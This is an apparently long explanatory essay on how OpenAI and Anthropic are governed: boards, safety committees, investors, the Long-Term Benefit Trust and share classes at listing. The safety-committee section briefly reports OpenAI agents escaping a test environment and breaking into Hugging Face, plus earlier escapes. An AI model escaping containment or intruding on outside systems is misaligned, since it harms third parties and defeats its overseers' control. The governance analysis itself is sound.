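Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. Over the following year, the board added Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the robustness of AI systems; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. The new directors knew much more than their predecessors about running large organisations. Kolter was the only AI researcher among them, and none came from the same circles as Toner and McCauley.

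In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Its first task, according to OpenAI (2024), was to make recommendations to the full board within 90 days. Altman was one of its four members, so he was helping to oversee himself. In September he left the committee, Kolter took over as chair, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay releases.

Investors, meanwhile, wanted ordinary shares. The $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024 would convert to debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company. That December, OpenAI proposed to make the business an independent public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would be a minority shareholder without control. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that in Delaware the attorney general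 represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case means all of humanity. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed a revised plan on 28 October.

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the three arrangements:

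| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

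The Foundation appoints every director of the company through Class N shares, which only it holds. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds investor vetoes. Without the Foundation's written approval, the company can't change its stated mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors.

The other shareholders did get one right over the board. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. It will be hard to use. If the two-thirds is counted over all shares and the Foundation votes its 26% against, the share of the remaining stock needed is

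66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

Dilution would make it easier, and at a stake of 15% the figure would be 78%. Even then the Foundation would choose the replacements.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed where the public might be better off with caution. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it the same reason on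 a larger scale.

The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion in grants over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). One billion dollars was about 0.6% of its assets. The foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to run its health work, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

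### The safety committee and the overlapping boards

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but attends its meetings as an observer.

The power to delay a release is smaller than the power the old board used to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it may be more useful, because a delay costs nobody their job and gives people little reason to resign. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony but notes that the details are secret, so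 outsiders can't tell whether the delays lasted a day or three months, or what they prevented. The testimony is still the clearest evidence from any of these companies that directors have used a formal power over the safety of a model.

The committee did not prevent the worst incident so far. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own systems were responsible. The committee's power to halt releases did not help, because no release was involved. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models, which ought to include how it tests them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain could find no staff assigned to help them. When a lawyer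 at the trial asked Taylor about safety research at the nonprofit, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety".

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it imposing its values on the business. The old board had tried to exert control in November 2023, and Kolter's testimony came later, but Weissman's basic objection holds because the same people can hardly act as a check on themselves, however conscientious they are.

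Some of these directors have their own business interests in OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by another group of critics, lists D'Angelo's personal stake in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract, and Taylor's position as chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

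The agreements with the attorneys general required the appointment, by late October 2026, of a second director who would serve only the Foundation. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment researcher, and put him on the safety committee. He is the first director since Toner and McCauley to come from the existential-risk community. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he asked people not to read his appointment as an endorsement.

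The Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also serve on the company's board. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, would need the votes of four of those nine to replace the people who run the company. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, and its critics want it to confirm that the Foundation's rights would survive the listing. The agreement with California allows the Foundation's directors to give up the Class N shares. They may also consent to a charter change that weakens the Foundation's rights, and need only give the attorney general 21 days' notice first.

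## Anthropic's first investors and their influence

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. By late May 2021 they had raised $124 million, which Anthropic (2021) said it would spend on research that needed a lot of computing power. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Schmidt had attended DeepMind's safety meeting at SpaceX as Google's chairman. The other publicly named investors were James McClave, a private individual, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. None of the named investors was a venture-capital firm.

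### Why the founders chose these investors

Tallinn had known Dario Amodei since at least 2011, when they spoke by phone. While Amodei was at OpenAI, Tallinn met him regularly and offered to pay for safety research there, though he never put money into OpenAI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, Tallinn then asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capitalists first, because Tallinn wanted to take another investor's place rather than give Anthropic extra money that would speed up its work.

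Tallinn has said on an online forum that he thinks the founders took his money because they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its own investors' money, so it wants to see a product early. But Amodei said in a statement accompanying the round that Anthropic expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term" (reproduced in MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic*). Tallinn also thinks it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to investors who shared their worries helped the founders recruit.

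Tallinn is certain that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* instead reports that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they thought its unusual structure and fixation on safety made it a bad bet. Both accounts could be partly right. Some firm would probably have backed the people who had built GPT-3, but it might have asked them to set up a more ordinary company first. If so, the founders did choose their investors, but from fewer options than Tallinn suggests.

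No venture firm owns more than 2% of Anthropic today. One of Newcomer's sources said the company had told investors it wanted to keep them below that level so that nobody had outsized control.

The first-round investors didn't get control either. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives the company's valuation in that round as $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, from the data firm PitchBook. Depending on which figure is right and whether it includes the new money, the investors' combined $124 million bought between 17% and 27% of the company. Tallinn paid about $60 million over this round and the next, according to Ámbito, so he can't have supplied more than half of the first-round money.

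Demis Hassabis may also have been an early investor, according to a report that Semafor relayed in May 2026. Semafor added that Amodei considers him a role model. Hassabis shared the founders' worries about AGI, but he was running one of their main competitors, so he could hardly have asked for a board seat or confidential papers. Any influence he had on Anthropic probably came from Amodei's respect for him, which did not depend on his owning shares.

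### A director in Tallinn's place

Tallinn turned down a board seat because of his work at the Future of Life Institute. He told Semafor that he still wanted somebody he trusted on the board to represent his worries about AI, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser.

Luke Muehlhauser was an obvious choice to represent concerns about existential risk on Anthropic's board. He had run Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then worked on AI at Open Philanthropy. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, he could also act on those concerns within his legal duties as a director.

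Muehlhauser was less well placed to be independent. His employer, Open Philanthropy, got most of its money from Moskovitz, another investor in the round. One of his bosses there, Karnofsky, was the husband of Daniela Amodei and the brother-in-law of Dario Amodei, the two most senior executives of the company Muehlhauser was overseeing. There is no sign that these ties affected his judgement. But voting against the Amodeis would have been awkward for him at work, and Tallinn could have found someone who didn't have that problem.

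Muehlhauser seems to have joined in 2021, since Tallinn proposed him instead of taking a seat himself. He stepped down in May 2024, and Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced a new director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. Kreps was the first director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees were gaining the power to fill seats. Tallinn is not known to have proposed anyone else.

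Other investors did get someone on the board. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital became a director when Anthropic raised its third round in May 2023. Anthropic described her as a partner who focused on investments in growing software companies. Her firm had invested to make money, and for a year she served alongside Muehlhauser, who was on the board because Tallinn was worried about existential risk.

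Nothing public shows how Muehlhauser voted. During his roughly three years on the board, Anthropic held back its first chatbot, set up the trust, took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and released a model that outdid its rivals'. He may have influenced all of these decisions or none. The only evidence connecting his departure to that last release is that he left two months after it.

After that, the early investors had formal access to the board as observers. Moskovitz has confirmed that he is one. The evidence about Tallinn is weaker. In the April 2026 interview, Hsu said he thought Tallinn had a permanent observer seat, and Tallinn answered the next question without correcting him.

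### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published a call for a six-month pause. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed it.

He told Semafor he was disappointed because he had hoped to steer the technology towards safety by investing, but "Plan A failed". He complained of a dissonance between worrying in private and avoiding public steps to address the worry. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Anthropic added that it was helpful for people to start debating how to make AI safer.

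Clark's answer was reasonable up to a point, since a company that signs one petition has to explain why it won't sign the next. But individuals at Anthropic could still sign petitions and statements. In May 2023 Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not call for anyone to stop doing anything, so it required a laboratory to give up much less than the Future of Life Institute's letter would have.

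Anthropic also had other investors to consider by then. Google had just invested $300 million, well over twice the entire first round, and Anthropic was looking for more. A promise to stop training for six months would have been hard to explain to prospective investors. Even if Tallinn had been on the board, he would have needed to persuade most of the other directors, and they would have had good reason to ask him to recuse himself because the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter.

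He still thought highly of the company, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems. In the same interview he said that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen and could have released its chatbot much earlier.

### A smaller voice

Tallinn told Äripäev's technology site in September 2025 that several funding rounds since the first had considerably diluted the Anthropic holding of Metaplanet, his investment company. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. The $124 million raised in 2021 was less than 0.1% of that total.

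The filing does not give Tallinn's holding. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the only large outside shareholders named in the filing are Amazon, with about 14.7% after the listing, and Alphabet, with about 13.7%. Anthropic left out investors who held less than 5% and were not selling. The exact percentages that newspapers have printed for Tallinn are estimates, and NDTV Profit notes that his real stake isn't public.

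Each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together that comes to 23.6 million, the total number of existing shares on offer. So Tallinn and Moskovitz were not selling, and each must have held less than 5%.

That puts a ceiling on their votes. After the listing, a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the voting power on ordinary matters, and everyone else's votes count within the remaining 49.9%. An investor with just under 5% of the voting stock would have at most

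5% × 49.9% ≈ 2.5%

of the total. Each founder's personal shares, 3.2% of the voting stock, carry 1.6% of the votes by the same arithmetic.

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations. Tallinn had for years wanted an AI company to hold back in this way, and he called the decision the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not restrain themselves. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in it, he said "not directly". He explained that the board had grown so much that each stakeholder had "less and less voice". Tallinn, who lives in Estonia, added that things moved so fast that it was hard to follow them without being in town.

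Tallinn had no obvious reason to play down his influence. He had just praised the decision, and claiming some credit would have helped him answer the critics who ask why he invested. His "not directly" leaves room for some indirect influence. He had helped fund founders who took the danger seriously, and he may have influenced the board's early makeup. But the founders held back Mythos in April 2026, and they would presumably have done so even if he had sold his shares the year before.

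When a board adds directors, a non-voting observer has a smaller share of the discussion. Comments the observer makes at meetings held every few months also become less likely to influence decisions before executives make them.

### The promise about the frontier

Anthropic trained a version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Toner's paper, which implicitly criticized OpenAI, compared the timing of the two companies' releases. Claude 2, released in July, was still weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

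Several people outside Anthropic thought it had a rule about advancing the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable AI systems in existence. Moskovitz wrote on an online forum that the company's policy was not to advance it. The post was later removed, but other users had read it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist with a large following among AI researchers, then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Branwen came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first, so that it could keep up without adding to the race.

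A forum writer has since reported that Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who invested in Anthropic's second round, had the same impression as Moskovitz, but this claim has only one source.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most of the usual tests. When another forum user raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social event, some of them said it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been what the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. They agreed it was weird that Moskovitz had thought otherwise, and the conversation moved on.

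The public statements from those years support the employees' account of what Anthropic literally said and Moskovitz's account of what it intended. Anthropic's leaders said that they shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other laboratories. In March 2023, the company wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It said it was releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A reader could reasonably expect this restraint to continue, but the statement didn't include a promise that it would.

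Perhaps Moskovitz and Branwen mistook Amodei's description of his plans for a promise. Both are careful people and they remember much the same thing, which counts against this explanation, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei must have discussed strategy with dozens of investors, recruits and writers. If he described his current plan to 30 of them, and one in five took it as a promise, six would remember a promise today. The other 24 would have no reason to post about it. Branwen also wrote after reading about Moskovitz's belief, which may have sharpened a vague memory.

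Amodei may have expressed himself badly. The forum user who questioned the employees thinks this would still be bad, because someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology shouldn't mislead an important backer even by accident.

Or he may have meant it and changed his mind, which would fit the dates rather well. Within about five weeks of his conversation with Branwen, Anthropic had lost its biggest backer in the collapse of FTX, and ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted a chatbot. A plan to stay in second place made more sense in October 2022, when Anthropic had a rich backer and the public was paying little attention, than a year later, when the company had to earn money and persuade Amazon and Google to invest.

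The less charitable possibility is that Amodei lied, or chose words that would reassure people without committing him to anything. The impression he gave certainly helped Anthropic with investors and recruits who feared a race. But Branwen wasn't an investor, so Amodei had less to gain by deceiving him than by deceiving Moskovitz, and for a year and a half the company did roughly what Branwen says Amodei described. People can also half-deceive themselves by sincerely holding to a plan that they would drop as soon as it required a sacrifice.

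The most likely explanation seems to be that Amodei had a real plan, stated it too firmly, and later abandoned it. Even so, Anthropic is open to criticism, because nobody there is known to have told Moskovitz that the plan had changed. By October 2026 the change was complete. According to thezvi, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Recursive self-improvement is the process that convinced Tallinn in 2009 that AI could kill everyone.

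### Why no investor could enforce it

Moskovitz could do very little about it. Share purchase contracts usually state that the written documents are the entire agreement, which makes it hard to rely on an earlier conversation. A court would also have wanted a definite promise. It would have had to decide what counts as the frontier, whether Anthropic had promised not to build such a model or only not to release it, and how long the promise was meant to last. Moskovitz and Branwen may not even be describing the same promise.

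He could have tried to sue for misrepresentation instead, but he would have needed to show that Amodei didn't really have the plan he was describing, since changing one's mind later isn't fraud. He would also have needed to show a loss, and the investors got richer. Anthropic was worth $965 billion by May 2026, according to Ámbito, more than a thousand times its value in the first round. If releasing Claude 3 Opus did any damage, it harmed the public, not the investors, by speeding up the race.

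A written veto might have worked if the first-round investors had secured a clause requiring their consent before Anthropic released any model that scored higher than every publicly available one on a list of named tests. Claude 3 Opus would probably have triggered it. No such clause is known to exist, and there are good reasons to doubt it would have lasted. Assuming every investor paid the same price, Tallinn had at most 48% of the first round. He would probably have needed an ally such as Moskovitz to block a release, and Anthropic could have sought a majority among the others. Amazon, which promised up to $4 billion in September 2023, would surely have questioned the clause, and the early investors would then have had to choose between giving it up and costing Anthropic the money.

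Still, Anthropic would have had to ask them and argue openly that its policy should change. Moskovitz had nothing in writing, so he learned of the change when everyone else did. Musk made the same mistake at OpenAI on a larger scale.

### FTX's shares

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, invested far more in early Anthropic than Tallinn or Moskovitz did, but had even less say in the company. He also funded projects meant to reduce existential risk, including risk from AI. In April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees, he led its second funding round, which raised $580 million. The other investors Anthropic listed included Singh; Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm; Tallinn; McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

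FTX invested about $500 million in non-voting shares, according to a correction Tallinn posted on a forum. That was 86% of the round and 71% of the money Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. The shares gave FTX a large claim on the company's future value but no vote in electing its directors.

Bankman-Fried might have had some practical influence if he had stayed rich, because Anthropic would have wanted more money from him. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His shares passed to the managers of the bankruptcy, whose job was to repay FTX's customers and who cared about AI safety only if it affected the shares' price.

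They sold the stake, by then about 8% of Anthropic, in 2024. In March they sold roughly two thirds of it for $884 million, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* wrongly gives as the price of the whole holding. The largest buyer was a subsidiary of Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, which paid about $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, and funds run by Fidelity also bought shares. The rest was sold in June for about $450 million, with the venture firm G Squared as the largest buyer.

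Within two years, a block of shares went from a man who said he feared AI would end the world to a bankruptcy estate and then to Abu Dhabi. The shares carried no votes, so Anthropic's board had no reason to notice. Votes would have given Bankman-Fried a way to hold Anthropic to the policy that Singh reportedly believed in. But Bankman-Fried was running a fraud at the time, and the votes might later have gone to Abu Dhabi with the shares. Selling nonvoting shares leaves control with the founder, which makes sense to a founder who thinks of himself as the main safeguard but should make anyone who thinks the founder needs watching uneasy.

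Anthropic has continued to give investors non-voting shares, and thezvi explains that Amazon and Google both hold them. These two companies are much harder to ignore than FTX was, because Anthropic needs their computers and has agreed to spend about $110 billion with each. FTX had supplied only cash, which Anthropic had already received.

In 2025, when Anthropic was considering money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei told his staff that an investor who might join future rounds has some "soft power", even without formal rights. He thought Anthropic should see how much it could raise without agreeing to any conditions, and then refuse if the investors asked for them.

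## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic planned from its first funding round to give part of its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In the meantime, lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design, and the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had five trustees.

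Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from ordinary company law, under which only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over prices and terms, but the public has no contract with an AI company and can't charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic thought these risks might be larger than those of any earlier industry. It therefore wanted a majority of its directors to answer to someone other than investors.

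A worried investor like Tallinn only partly fills that gap, because dilution reduces his share of the votes and he gets richer if the company races. Trustees have neither problem, but they have no money to withhold, so their power depends heavily on what the governing documents allow.

### How the trust works

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic created when it closed its third funding round in May 2023. The stock pays little or nothing, but its holder can elect and remove a set number of directors, which rose in stages. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that the trust could elect one of the five directors at that time, and would be able to elect two from July and three from November.

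The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier, as a reader pointed out in the forum discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Amazon and Google invested billions, which brought the step forward by two and a half years.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a purpose trust. It has a goal instead of beneficiaries, who in most trusts can sue trustees who neglect them. The goal is the same as the company's, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit while balancing that aim against shareholders' financial interests. The trustees are therefore not instructed to put safety first. The company can enforce the trust's terms in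 court, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but Morley and his colleagues mention no such right for the public.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of interviews. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must consult the directors and the chief executive first. They serve one-year terms. They get advance notice of certain major actions and can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

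Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, report that trustees often attend board meetings and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Their pay doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits, but a trustee who wants to keep the job for another year has some reason to stay on good terms with the other trustees and with the management they consult.

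### Who can change or end it

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can act without them. Anthropic did not at first disclose the size of the supermajority required. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), by a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety promises, argued that the company would have published the figure if it were reassuring.

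He then got the company's charter from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which he also wrote, quotes the thresholds. Shareholders could reach them by either of two routes:

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each consenting separately | More than half of the founders' voting stock, of the first-round stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the first-round stock, 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
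| All voting shares counted together | 75% | 85% |

Neither count includes non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google had no vote. Both routes also required three quarters of the directors to agree. On a board of five that means four votes, so any two directors could block it.

These numbers are better for the trust than Stein-Perlman had feared. At the time of the listing, the seven founders held about 22% of the ordinary voting stock, which left everybody else with 78%. If the proportions were similar shortly before the listing, outside investors could not have reached 85% without at least some of the founders, and the other route required the founders' consent. The trust was fairly safe from investors as long as the founders wanted to keep it, but much less safe if both groups wanted it gone.

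The first route also gave Tallinn and Moskovitz a small power that neither is known to have used. Tallinn held at most 48% of the first-round stock, so with one or two allies he could have blocked that route, but not the other. Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company lists, which ends a right of this kind.

The Trust Agreement matters as well as the charter. It sets out the trustees' duties and the rights of others against them, but as of 2024 Anthropic had not published it. Stein-Perlman suspected that it gave shareholders most of their power, and he worried that investors could use their right to enforce the trust to subvert it. He later wrote that somebody independent had told him the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the rules. He also came to think the voting thresholds were reasonable, but he still wanted Anthropic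 to publish the agreement or let an outsider read it.

Two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, think the trust is workable because shareholders have the power to end it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) summarises their paper, whose main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission and whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried thinks the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman failed in the same way. He argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will push for what they want but stop before they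 provoke a fight.

Stein-Perlman had predicted much the same behaviour and considered it a defect, since trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object cannot stop a lucrative release. Fried's argument is convincing for ordinary disagreements, where a compromise usually serves everyone, but weaker for the extreme cases that Anthropic says the trust is for. If a model might kill a great many people, the trustees would have to oppose the investors and hope that the model was fixed before they were removed.

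### The trustees

Only one of the five founding trustees remains:

| Trustee | Background | On the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly GiveWell | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, then the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
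| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court, Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Federal Reserve, Nobel laureate in economics | Since 2026 |

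Several of the founding trustees had ties to effective altruism. Robinson had worked for two of the movement's central organisations, Shah had worked at GiveWell, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* describes Christiano as a prolific writer on the movement's forums. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's arrival and the departures of Bahl and Robinson, Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition. Anthropic says Bernanke's expertise bears on how AI is changing the economy.

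The table doesn't show that the trust has stopped worrying about existential risk. Bahl and Shah had made their careers in global health and development, and a tie to effective altruism is weak evidence of what someone thinks about AI. The trust lost its expertise in AI safety when Matheny and Christiano left, by April 2024. Bahl, Robinson and Shah then ran the trust for more than a year without filling the two seats. Bernanke seems the trustee furthest from effective altruism and AI safety, yet he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, as a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post noticed.

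Nobody now on the list specialises in whether AI systems do what people intend. Trustees can hire advisers, and their main job is choosing directors, which a former central banker may do very well. But someone has to recognise when a company's safety case is flawed. Christiano could have done that himself, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

The newer trustees may be more independent than the first group, who came from the same circles as many of Anthropic's founders and early staff. It is harder to vote against friends. But Cuéllar's departure is a reason for doubt, because he left after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which reduced the trust to three members. Nothing suggests that he had the job in mind while he was a trustee. Still, trustees who can move straight into senior posts at the company they oversee are less disinterested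 than a ban on owning shares makes them look. A waiting period of a few years would remove the problem.

### The directors it chose

The trust has been slow to use its main power. According to AI Lab Watch, the trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Jay Kreps until May 2024. This was soon after Stein-Perlman's post complaining about the secrecy. One reader suspected that Anthropic was trying to save face, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence.

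Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. By then the trust had been entitled to three seats for six months. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined in February 2026, though Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen him. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026, and Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

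That majority came seventeen months after the trust gained the right to it, and it is not obvious who was in it. The board had seven members, so a majority needed a fourth person besides Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, some readers assumed that this was Liddell. Others, including one who cited an earlier charter, thought Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, because her seat had passed to the trust in November 2024 and the trust had left her in it. If they are right, the independent majority included the company's president. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, less than six weeks after the announcement.

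None of the trust's known choices was prominent in AI safety. Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn had proposed, had spent his career on it, and one reader regretted that nobody similar replaced him. The trust may have wanted people with the standing to argue with Dario Amodei about a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Narasimhan also brings useful experience from an industry where companies must persuade a regulator that a product is safe before they can sell it.

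### The listing and the five kinds of share

Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, published a version in October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to six technology companies.

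The prospectus divides ownership from control more thoroughly than most. NDTV Profit goes through the five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and most others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
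| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |

The single Class F share is new. By 2026 outside money had diluted the founders to a small minority, and Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to Weinberg and Pau's source. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote. They also own ordinary shares, which Financial Express puts at between 241 million and 245 million each. If all seven vote those the same way, they have

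50.1% + (22.4% × 49.9%) ≈ 61%

New share issues can reduce the second part of that sum, but they can't dilute the first part or the trust's share. Tallinn and Moskovitz had no protection from dilution when they invested in 2021.

The founders keep their special vote until two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain in the company that holds the share. A founder can lose membership in that company by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Once the special vote ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, KSL reports. This division makes a hostile takeover slower.

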